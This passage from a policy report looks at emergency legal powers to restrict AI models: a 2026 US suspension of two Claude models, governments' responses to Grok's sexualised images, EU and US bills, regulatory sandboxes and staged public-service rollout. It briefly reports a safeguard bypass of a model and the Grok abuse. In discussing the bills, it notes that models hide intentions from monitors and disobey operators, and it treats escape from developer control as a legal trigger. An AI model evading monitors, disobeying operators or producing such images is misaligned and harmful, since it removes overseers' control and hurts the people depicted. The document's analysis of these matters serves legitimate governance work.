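A government can disconnect its own server, but it needs legal authority to make a private company withdraw an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to know well before a crisis who will act and with what authority. A law that provides this authority has six parts.

| Part | What the law has to settle |
|---|---|
| Trigger | What must have happened, or be about to happen |
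| Decision maker | Who can issue the order |
| Standard of proof | How sure that person must be |
| Means of enforcement | What happens to a company that disobeys |
| Time limit | When the order lapses |
| Right of appeal | Who can overturn it, and whether it stays in force meanwhile |

The strength of evidence needed to restrict an AI system depends on how long the restriction can last. People may accept an order based on weak evidence if it lapses after a week, but probably not if it can last for years.

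### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could access two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

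The letter gave two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets officials require a licence for a product when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence services will obtain it.

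Both grounds were legally doubtful. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying such a rule to all foreigners worldwide.

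The government's evidence is harder to assess. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said it had seen this method reveal a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check the company's account.

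The power was weak on most of the six parts. The trigger was broad, and the commerce secretary could decide alone. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The letter had no expiry date. The 2018 Act exempts most such decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. This helps explain why a customer who sued argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Enforcement was stronger, because people who break export-control law can go to prison.

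On 26 June a second letter allowed certain "trusted partners", mainly organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day, 19 days after the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. So other developers could not learn from the episode how to avoid the same controls.

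### Licensing without a statute

OpenAI limited its next release without an order. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

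A request has none of the six parts, so OpenAI had no finding to dispute, no deadline to wait for, and little it could appeal, since it had itself decided to cooperate. It had also just seen what happened to a competitor.

Critics from different political camps called this licensing without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation, a pro-technology think tank, described it in *What Should Be Done* (2026) as a "de facto involuntary" regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worried that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model, or hold back one company's release while allowing its rival's. The June executive order on voluntary testing expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal website, argued that a compulsory scheme would need authority from an existing law or a new one.

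Suspicion of retaliation made this worse. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why the government had singled out this company's models. The action may still have been justified, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done the same. But officials cannot show that they acted for the right reasons without publishing their evidence or criteria.

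The episode showed that a government can take a widely used model offline within hours. This was possible because the developer was American, ran the models on computers it controlled, and chose to obey the order before disputing it.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The dates below are in 2026.

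| Government | Action | Early result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Lifted the block on 1 February, after written commitments from X |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January, after two notices to X | Lifted the block on 23 January, after X added safeguards |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok in mid-January | Restored access about a week later |
| Britain | Opened an investigation of X on 12 January; made creating such images an offence from early February | People who make the images can be prosecuted |
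| California | Opened an investigation on 14 January; demanded on 16 January that xAI stop | A threat of legal action |
| European Union | Ordered X to keep documents on 8 January; opened a formal investigation on 26 January | No interim measures when the investigation opened |

X changed Grok while most of these governments were still gathering information. On 9 January it limited image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers, which British ministers condemned as turning abuse into a premium service. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The blocks, the British investigation and the Californian one all came within five days, so it is hard to tell which government's action prompted the changes. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even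 when told that those people had not consented.

The Asian governments acted fastest because their laws let a ministry or regulator order internet providers to block a service without first proving a breach in court. A block does not require the company's cooperation, which is useful when the company is foreign. But it also cuts off people who use the chatbot for harmless purposes such as homework, and anyone with a virtual private network can get around it. A government could also use this power to block a chatbot because its answers criticised the government.

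Ofcom, the British communications regulator, is bound by more safeguards and so moves more slowly. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it needs a court order to have a service blocked. Its investigation concerned X as a platform. Ofcom said that it could not investigate images created in the separate Grok app because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. This limit had little to do with speed, since Parliament had written the conditions for Ofcom to act with services in mind where users share content with one another. Ministers then promised to bring all chatbots within the law.

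### The European Union's powers

The EU pursued Grok mainly under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms. The act lets the European Commission impose interim measures when users face an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely on first examination. The Commission warned X that it might use this power if the service did not change enough.

Under the AI Act, a national authority that finds that an AI system, such as a recruitment tool, breaches the rules can order the supplier to correct or withdraw it by a deadline the authority sets, up to 15 working days. If the supplier does not comply, the authority can provisionally restrict the system within its own country, which can protect people while the measure is reviewed. Other member states and the Commission generally have three months from being notified to object. If any of them objects, the Commission has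 to decide within six months of the same notification whether the measure was justified.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Before issuing an order, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers binding. A developer that defies an order faces fines under the Act. Developers can challenge an order in the EU's General Court, but a challenge does not automatically suspend the order.

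The Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 93 since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. The procedure is well suited to a developer that neglects its duties for months, but poorly suited to an emergency. A national authority can set a deadline of up to 15 working days, or three weeks, which is slightly longer than the entire American suspension of Fable.

### The American proposals

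Two bills before Congress would replace improvised powers with statutory ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It would allow emergency orders, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

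| | Export controls, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Decision maker | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting two others |
| Standard of proof | No published finding | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Determination that the incident occurred |
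| Enforcement | Export-control penalties, including prison | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal if wilful | Up to $20 million a day |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a fresh finding | None |
| Appeal | Very limited | Fast hearing, then federal courts | Reconsideration within five days, then a federal court; the order stays in force |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control. The government would have to justify its order at the hearing and lift it once the company met the stated conditions. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act. That might not prevent another order like June's, since Commerce could again cite military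 intelligence.

The Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident, but it sets a low bar for what counts as one. An AI system hiding an intention from a monitor, or disobeying its operator in a "high-stakes context", would qualify even if nobody was hurt. Recent models do such things often enough that the secretary could probably find grounds to act against any major developer, and the main protection would be a requirement that the response be proportionate. The bill's most useful provision may be its requirement that large AI companies maintain the technical ability to slow, restrict or shut down their systems. Officials writing the rules would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether users could move to a backup.

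Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would give the decision to a judge. Its threshold resembles that of the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

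Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to restrict a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

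After June, Anthropic had good reason to want an independent judge. Its statement that month accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. The draft seems to overcorrect, because a judge without technical staff would have to resolve a dispute about an AI system's abilities, which the developer knows far more about than the government does.

California's recommendations of 18 November go furthest. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Legislators still have to define "emergency" as a legal trigger and settle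 the other five parts. A state order would have real force because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, but a federal law like Anthropic's draft would cancel it.

The three federal proposals would have been little help with Grok, which produced millions of abusive images but did not cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If Anthropic's account of the evidence is correct, none of them would have supported the June order either.

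### Slower powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not they involve AI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, in an investigation it began that summer. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

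Such inquiries can lead to strong restrictions, but they are slow. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, and the system wrongly flagged many customers. The FTC announced a five-year ban on the company's use of the technology in December 2023, more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using it. The agency can ask a court for an urgent injunction, but it has to show that the company is probably breaking the law, so it may not be able to stop a dangerous model whose developer has deceived nobody.

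An inquiry is slower than an emergency order, but it allows investigators to read internal documents and question executives under oath, so they may discover why a safeguard failed. The company can also answer before it loses anything. An emergency order could keep people safe while the inquiry runs.

### Speed and due process

The longer an order lasts, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Suppose that suspending a model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and that leaving it online might cause $1 billion in damage that the suspension would prevent. A five-day order costs $100 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the damage is above 10%. A 45-day order costs $900 million, so the chance would have to be above 90%. If the danger were an engineered pandemic costing $1 trillion, a chance above about 1 in 1,100 would justify even the 45-day order.

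These figures are invented, but they support a design in which officials can act at once on preliminary evidence and must then provide stronger evidence to keep the restriction in place. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this design, although 45 days is a long time for a company to be without its main product. A first order lasting a week or two would put more pressure on officials to assemble their evidence.

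Judicial approval can be fast. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, if necessary without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires after 14 days unless they extend it. A law could let a judge approve the first order on a low standard of proof and hold a full hearing before it expires. If a system is copying itself across networks, even a few hours may be too long, so officials would need to act first and seek approval the next day.

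Publishing the basis for an order matters as much as allowing the company to appeal it. A government may have to keep the details of a security flaw secret, but it can usually state which power it used, what kind of danger it saw and what the company must do to have the order lifted. Without that information, a court has little to review and other developers cannot tell which risks to fix.

### What an order cannot reach

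All these powers work best on a model that runs on its developer's own computers. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and some companies publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall such models, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards. An order to the developer would stop future downloads from its website but leave existing copies working. Stolen weights present the same problem.

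A government could still order websites to stop distributing an open model's weights, or cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. If an AI agent has copied itself onto rented servers, Mengesha and colleagues include access to the companies renting them out among the powers a state would need. A law aimed only at developers would not provide that access. These measures would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded model on privately owned machines.

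Acting before publication would be more effective, but American law makes it difficult. Thorlin (2026) finds in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, so Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections in case weights do count. Most of the best open models are also Chinese, so an American or European order would not stop their release.

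When open models will have a dangerous ability within months, an order restricting a closed model mainly delays access to that ability. The delay protects software only if the software's owners use the time to repair it. The June order initially also took Mythos 5 away from the people defending critical infrastructure, who waited two weeks to get it back.

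## Rules designed to be revised: sandboxes, review clauses and staged regulation

An emergency order can hold off a danger for a few weeks, but risks that persist need rules that stay in force longer, and rules about AI go out of date quickly. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing laws that let officials adjust the rules without waiting years for a new law.

### How rules can change without a new statute

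Legislators can put only the goal in the statute and leave the technical detail to standards. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and engineers on European standards committees work out how to measure it. Regulators presume that a company complies if it follows an official standard. When measurement improves, the committee can rewrite the standard without changing the law. Until the standard exists, companies have to guess what "appropriate" means.

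A parliament can also let officials change particular parts of a law, usually lists and thresholds. The European Commission can add uses to the AI Act's list of high-risk systems and change the computing threshold that identifies the most powerful general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already on the list, such as employment, education and policing. Companion chatbots don't fit any of these areas well, so treating them as high-risk would probably take a new law.

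Review clauses oblige officials to re-examine a law at set times. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, but it doesn't have to change them. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the law lapses unless they vote to keep it. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 combined a two-year expiry date with a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. Members of parliament voted to keep them every time, so a review can easily become a formality.

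A regulatory sandbox, in which a few companies test products under supervision, usually leaves existing rules unchanged. The regulator uses what it learns to clarify those rules or propose better ones. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) counts 66 sandboxes for data and technology worldwide, 31 of them specifically for AI.

### Four responses to ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is a convenient starting point for comparing how quickly governments responded, because it gave them all the same signal on the same day.

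| | First main rules on generative AI | Binding? | Months from ChatGPT to the rules | Months from the rules to a major revision or addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures, August 2023 | Yes | 8.5 | 24.5 (labelling rules) |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business, April 2024 | No | 17 | 11 (version 1.1) |
| Singapore | Framework for generative AI, May 2024 | No | 18 | 20 (framework for AI agents) |
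| European Union | AI Act, August 2024 | Yes | 20, or 32 until the duties on general-purpose models applied | 24 (first amendment) |

**China** regulates one kind of product at a time. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and let users switch off personalised suggestions. Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023, on generative AI that August, and on labelling in September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issues such rules with other ministries and doesn't need a vote in the legislature. Its first draft on generative AI, in April 2023, would have required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate. Three months later, after a public consultation, the final version required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted systems that they do not offer to the public.

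The drawback of this approach is that a single chatbot can fall under several overlapping sets of rules. China also had a motive for moving quickly that has little to do with safety. Its rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", and a chatbot that talks freely about politics is an urgent problem for a government that censors the news.

**Singapore** relies mainly on voluntary frameworks. It published its first in January 2019 and revised it a year later. Its framework for AI agents came out in January 2026, a year after OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that could use a web browser. The framework advises companies to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. Where guidance seems unlikely to work, Singapore passes narrow laws. In October 2024, for example, its parliament banned deepfakes of candidates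 during elections. Little public evidence exists on how many companies follow the voluntary frameworks.

Japan has applied METI's agile governance cycle most fully outside AI, in a 2020 law on large online marketplaces and app stores. The companies that run them report each year on how they treat sellers and handle complaints. METI evaluates the reports with outside experts and publishes its conclusions, which the companies are expected to act on. For AI, Japan has guidelines that officials can revise quickly and a 2025 law without penalties, under which the government can investigate a harmful case and advise the company. This probably works well with firms that care about their standing with the ministry, but it gives officials little leverage over firms that don't.

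The EU chose a single broad statute. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and ChatGPT was released during the negotiations, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models.

Voluntary rules were not quicker to write than binding ones. China's binding measures came out well before either voluntary framework because a few ministries could agree on them among themselves. None of the revisions was fast compared with the pace of AI progress. Japan's took 11 months, and at METR's latest rate, the length of software tasks AI can complete grows about eightfold in that time.

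### The AI Act's new timetable

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, eight months after the Commission proposed it (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The table follows European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies | Original date |
|---|---|---|
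| 2 February 2025 | First bans | Same |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Additional bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 | New; August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one AI sandbox in operation in each member state | August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as recruitment | August 2026 |
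| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys | August 2027 |

A lack of standards was one reason for the postponement. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. European Parliament Research reports that the first official standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and that the others are still in development. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

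The postponement is mainly a failure to deliver on time. Lawmakers had learned nothing to suggest that recruitment software was less risky than they thought in 2024. The delay will also have effects after 2027, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Sixteen more months of sales will therefore leave more exempt systems in use.

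If the rules had been enforced on time, small companies would have had to pay lawyers to interpret duties that a standard might later define differently. The Commission had suggested starting the high-risk rules once standards were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law. That would have fitted the reason for the delay better, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, which give companies more certainty. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose in 2027 between enforcing the rules without them and delaying again.

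Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only bought itself time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not reduce those demands. Someone who supports the duties has equally good reason to object to the delay.

The same amendment does include a real adaptation. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, it extends the Act's restrictions to non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after users began using Grok to digitally undress people. Lawmakers could move quickly because an amending bill was already under discussion when the scandal broke. Otherwise, they would have had to wait for the Commission to propose a change, since it cannot add a ban by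 itself.

### One sandbox from application to report

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI products that count as medical devices. The agency's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) documents the first round in detail.

Applications were open from 23 September to 7 October 2024, and about 40 developers applied. Two staff members assessed each application separately and took disagreements to a group discussion. They wanted products that could benefit patients, raised a real regulatory problem and were ready to test. They shortlisted nine developers, interviewed them and chose five, one of which dropped out when it became insolvent.

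One of the remaining four was Newton's Tree, whose product monitors other companies' AI tools in hospitals. The regulatory question was whether such monitoring could reveal problems earlier than staff reports. The company signed terms that were not legally binding, got a case manager from the MHRA and met with the agency at least once a week over the winter to design and run tests. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and regulators also discussed the problem at a workshop.

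The test covered 180 reports at two hospitals. At one, monitoring showed that clinicians were relying too heavily on an AI tool, partly because they were tired and short of time. Testing ended in March 2025, and the MHRA published its findings that October, a year after applications closed. It recommended considering guidance on who should watch for such problems and when to raise an alarm.

Another participant, AutoMedica, tested a chatbot that bases its answers on official clinical guidelines. The chatbot invented nothing in answer to 436 medical questions, while a model without the guidelines invented information 23 times. This is strong evidence that the technique helps, but weaker evidence that the product is safe. If *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which here is 0.7%. At that rate, 100,000 consultations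 would produce nearly 700 invented answers. The MHRA also did not examine participants' test data or technical files, so taking part did not certify that a product was safe.

A second round ended in March 2026. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes seven products, chosen from 51 applications. Part of the work concerned predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out how it expects to update a device, how it will test each update and which results would stop the update. Regulators can then approve a series of changes at once. This suits AI products because a manufacturer that needs fresh approval for every update may delay fixing a fault.

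The weak point of the MHRA's sandbox is the step from testing to guidance. An independent evaluation of the second round found that participants were very satisfied, but their most consistent request was for the lessons to be turned into clear guidance. In June 2026, 21 months after the first call for applications, the MHRA was still recommending that this be done. The sandbox now has funding for another three years, and the amount of new guidance would be a better measure of its success than the number of products tested.

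### Benefits to firms

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, for start-ups with new financial products. These firms struggle to raise money partly because investors cannot tell whether regulators will accept their products.

In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) studied whether the sandbox helped firms. Because the regulator admitted firms in successive groups, they could compare how funding changed for firms that entered and for similar firms that were outside the sandbox at the time. A general boom in financial technology would have raised funding for both groups, so it could not explain the difference. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital and were 50% more likely to raise any capital at all. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

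However, the regulator selects the participants and may pick firms that were about to do well anyway. Comparing earlier entrants with later ones reduces this problem, since the regulator chose both, but may not remove it. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) also found evidence of benefits beyond the participating firms.

Neither result shows that customers were safer. Investors might value a place in the sandbox because the regulator has made the firm's product less risky, or only because the firm is less likely to have trouble with the regulator. To tell these apart, researchers could compare complaints, refunds and losses per customer at sandbox firms and similar firms outside. The regulator could make it a condition of entry that sandbox firms supply their figures.

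### Protection of the public in Norway and Utah

Norway's data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021. The authority waives no rules for participants and publishes a detailed exit report on every project. In *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, Paul and Åm (2025) studied the sandbox's 16 projects up to the end of 2024, using official documents and interviews with three officials.

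In one project, a university had fifteen employees test Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's documents and emails. The project showed that if a student wrote to request special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot would have access to that health information without the student's consent. Copilot could also assess the feelings of people in a meeting. The university decided against full deployment. The sandbox probably did protect people in this case, though it would look like a failure if success were measured by the number of products launched.

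A welfare agency project to predict how long people would stay on sick leave went less well. The authority concluded that the agency lacked a sufficient legal basis for using people's data this way, and advised creating one. Paul and Åm found no sign that anyone had followed up on this advice, and officials told them they seldom have the resources to return to a project once it ends.

Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023) evaluated the sandbox for the authority in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens*, drawing on 25 interviews with the authority's staff, participants, outside experts and the ministries that paid for the sandbox. Participants rated it very highly. The evaluators found its effect on other organisations harder to measure, and they did not examine whether it was worth its cost. Applications had fallen from 25 in the first round to 6 in the fourth,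 which the authority attributed partly to less advertising.

Utah goes further and waives rules. In January 2026, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI to do this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

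The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, the doctor checks renewals soon after they are sent. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The system may not start a new prescription or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and recommended suspending it immediately. The board argued that each renewal is a chance to check for side effects and adjust the dose, so a patient who skips the check may stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that other doctors had reviewed the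 plan before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the company had to report monthly. It also invited the board to examine how often the AI and the doctors agreed.

The state's approach was reasonable for the first phase, but deciding when to end it is harder. If the system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, doctors would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If they later checked only 5% of renewals (a hypothetical figure), the system would have to process about 60,000 to give them the same chance.

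High agreement between the AI and the doctors could also be misleading. In the second round of the Airlock, the MHRA found that people may check an AI system less carefully once they are used to it being right. Doctors who approve many renewals might agree with the AI more often because they have stopped checking. Utah could test for this by occasionally inserting a renewal that is clearly wrong and seeing whether the doctor stops it.

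By October 2026 Utah had added more pilots, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems had signed on. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) lists acne care and physical therapy after childbirth among the new services. Utah's use of outside evaluators is an improvement, since neither the company nor the office that approved a pilot is well placed to judge it. The evaluators will be most useful if they compare the health of patients in the pilots with that of similar patients whose doctors renew prescriptions in the usual way.

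### Objections to adjustable rules

Companies complain that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. In the EU, for example, the final amendment delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems appeared in the official journal only on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that slower competitors could put off spending. Governments can limit the damage by keeping a law's goals stable, changing only the methods, and making changes on fixed dates with enough notice. But outdated rules also create uncertainty, because nobody knows how a regulator will apply them to a new product.

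Regulators who work closely with companies also risk coming to see the law as the companies do. Paul and Åm describe an official at Norway's data protection authority who regarded legal barriers to innovation as something to raise with the ministry, though the barriers came from the law that the authority enforces. Sandboxes also compete with enforcement for staff. In 2023 the authority had 68 employees and more than 4,200 new cases, and one official said that sandbox work sometimes meant forgoing enforcement action.

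Norway's safeguards reasonably address much of these concerns. Participants get no exemption, and anyone can read the exit report to see whether the authority was lenient with them. EU sandboxes will be somewhat more generous, because participants who follow the agreed plan in good faith cannot be fined for breaches during the test, though they remain liable for harm to others. A regulator could also keep its sandbox team separate from the inspectors who may later investigate the same company.

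Critics are right that a sandbox with four or seven participants provides little evidence about an industry. But even one product can show that a rule is unclear, and the regulator can then clarify it for everyone. Relaxing a safety rule requires far more evidence than four products can provide. Officials need something closer to a clinical trial, with a comparison group and enough users to detect rare harm.

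The objection about democratic control is harder to answer. Standards committees rewrite important details in meetings that few voters know about, and company engineers often have more time to attend than consumer groups do. In Utah, an office can agree with one company to set aside rules that legislators passed. But legislators authorised this, and the office must report its findings to them. They also set the law that created the office to expire in 2025 and later extended it, so they have had at least one chance to stop the scheme.

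Parliaments can keep more control without voting on every technical change. They can list the protections that officials may never waive, keep a right to veto delegated changes (as the EU does), and require each waiver to be published before it takes effect. If Utah had published the Doctronic agreement a month before launch, the medical board could have raised its objections before any patient used the system.

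## Agile methods in digital public services

Governments can release their own AI systems gradually through agile delivery, the software method that inspired agile governance. This resembles a sandbox, which admits a few private products at a time. However, an early version of a benefits tool may leave someone unable to pay the rent, a more serious harm than the annoyance an early shopping app may cause. Public bodies therefore need checks that agile delivery does not provide by itself.

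### From discovery to full release

British government teams usually build a service in four stages: discovery, alpha, beta and live. During discovery they study the problem, and may find that a clearer letter would solve it without any software. In alpha they build prototypes and throw most of them away. Beta is a limited release that starts with invited users, and live is the full service.

The table follows an invented tool that picks out housing benefit claims with missing documents.

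| Stage | Work on the tool | What governance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Staff find out why claims take so long | A named owner, who can decide against using AI |
| Prototype | Engineers run the tool on old claims | An impact assessment of who could lose out and how they could appeal |
| Limited release | Two offices use the tool for three months | Measures of harm, such as the share of valid claims it delays, compared with two offices that do without it |
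| Full release | All offices use the tool | A stopping condition, such as switching it off if it delays more than 2% of valid claims in any month |

A stopping condition works like Xavier's if-then triggers, so the team should write it before the limited release and apply it from the first day. Once a tool is running, its owner has a reason to explain away bad figures.

The US government has some of the most detailed rules for the later stages. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a tool before using it. If the supplier keeps its model secret, the agency can still send it test cases and check the answers. The agency must also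 complete an impact assessment, get comments on it from a colleague who did not help develop the tool, and have an official sign to accept the risk. After launch, it must monitor the tool for harm and, where appropriate, let people appeal to a human.

An agency must discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet these requirements. The rule is less clear about a tool that is fully documented but performs poorly. Agencies need a plan for stopping AI that is not "performing at an appropriate level", but each agency decides what level is appropriate.

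In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) advises audit and risk committees in public bodies on how to follow AI from planning to scaling. These committees sit outside the AI projects, so they are well placed to ask who would switch a tool off and at what point.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

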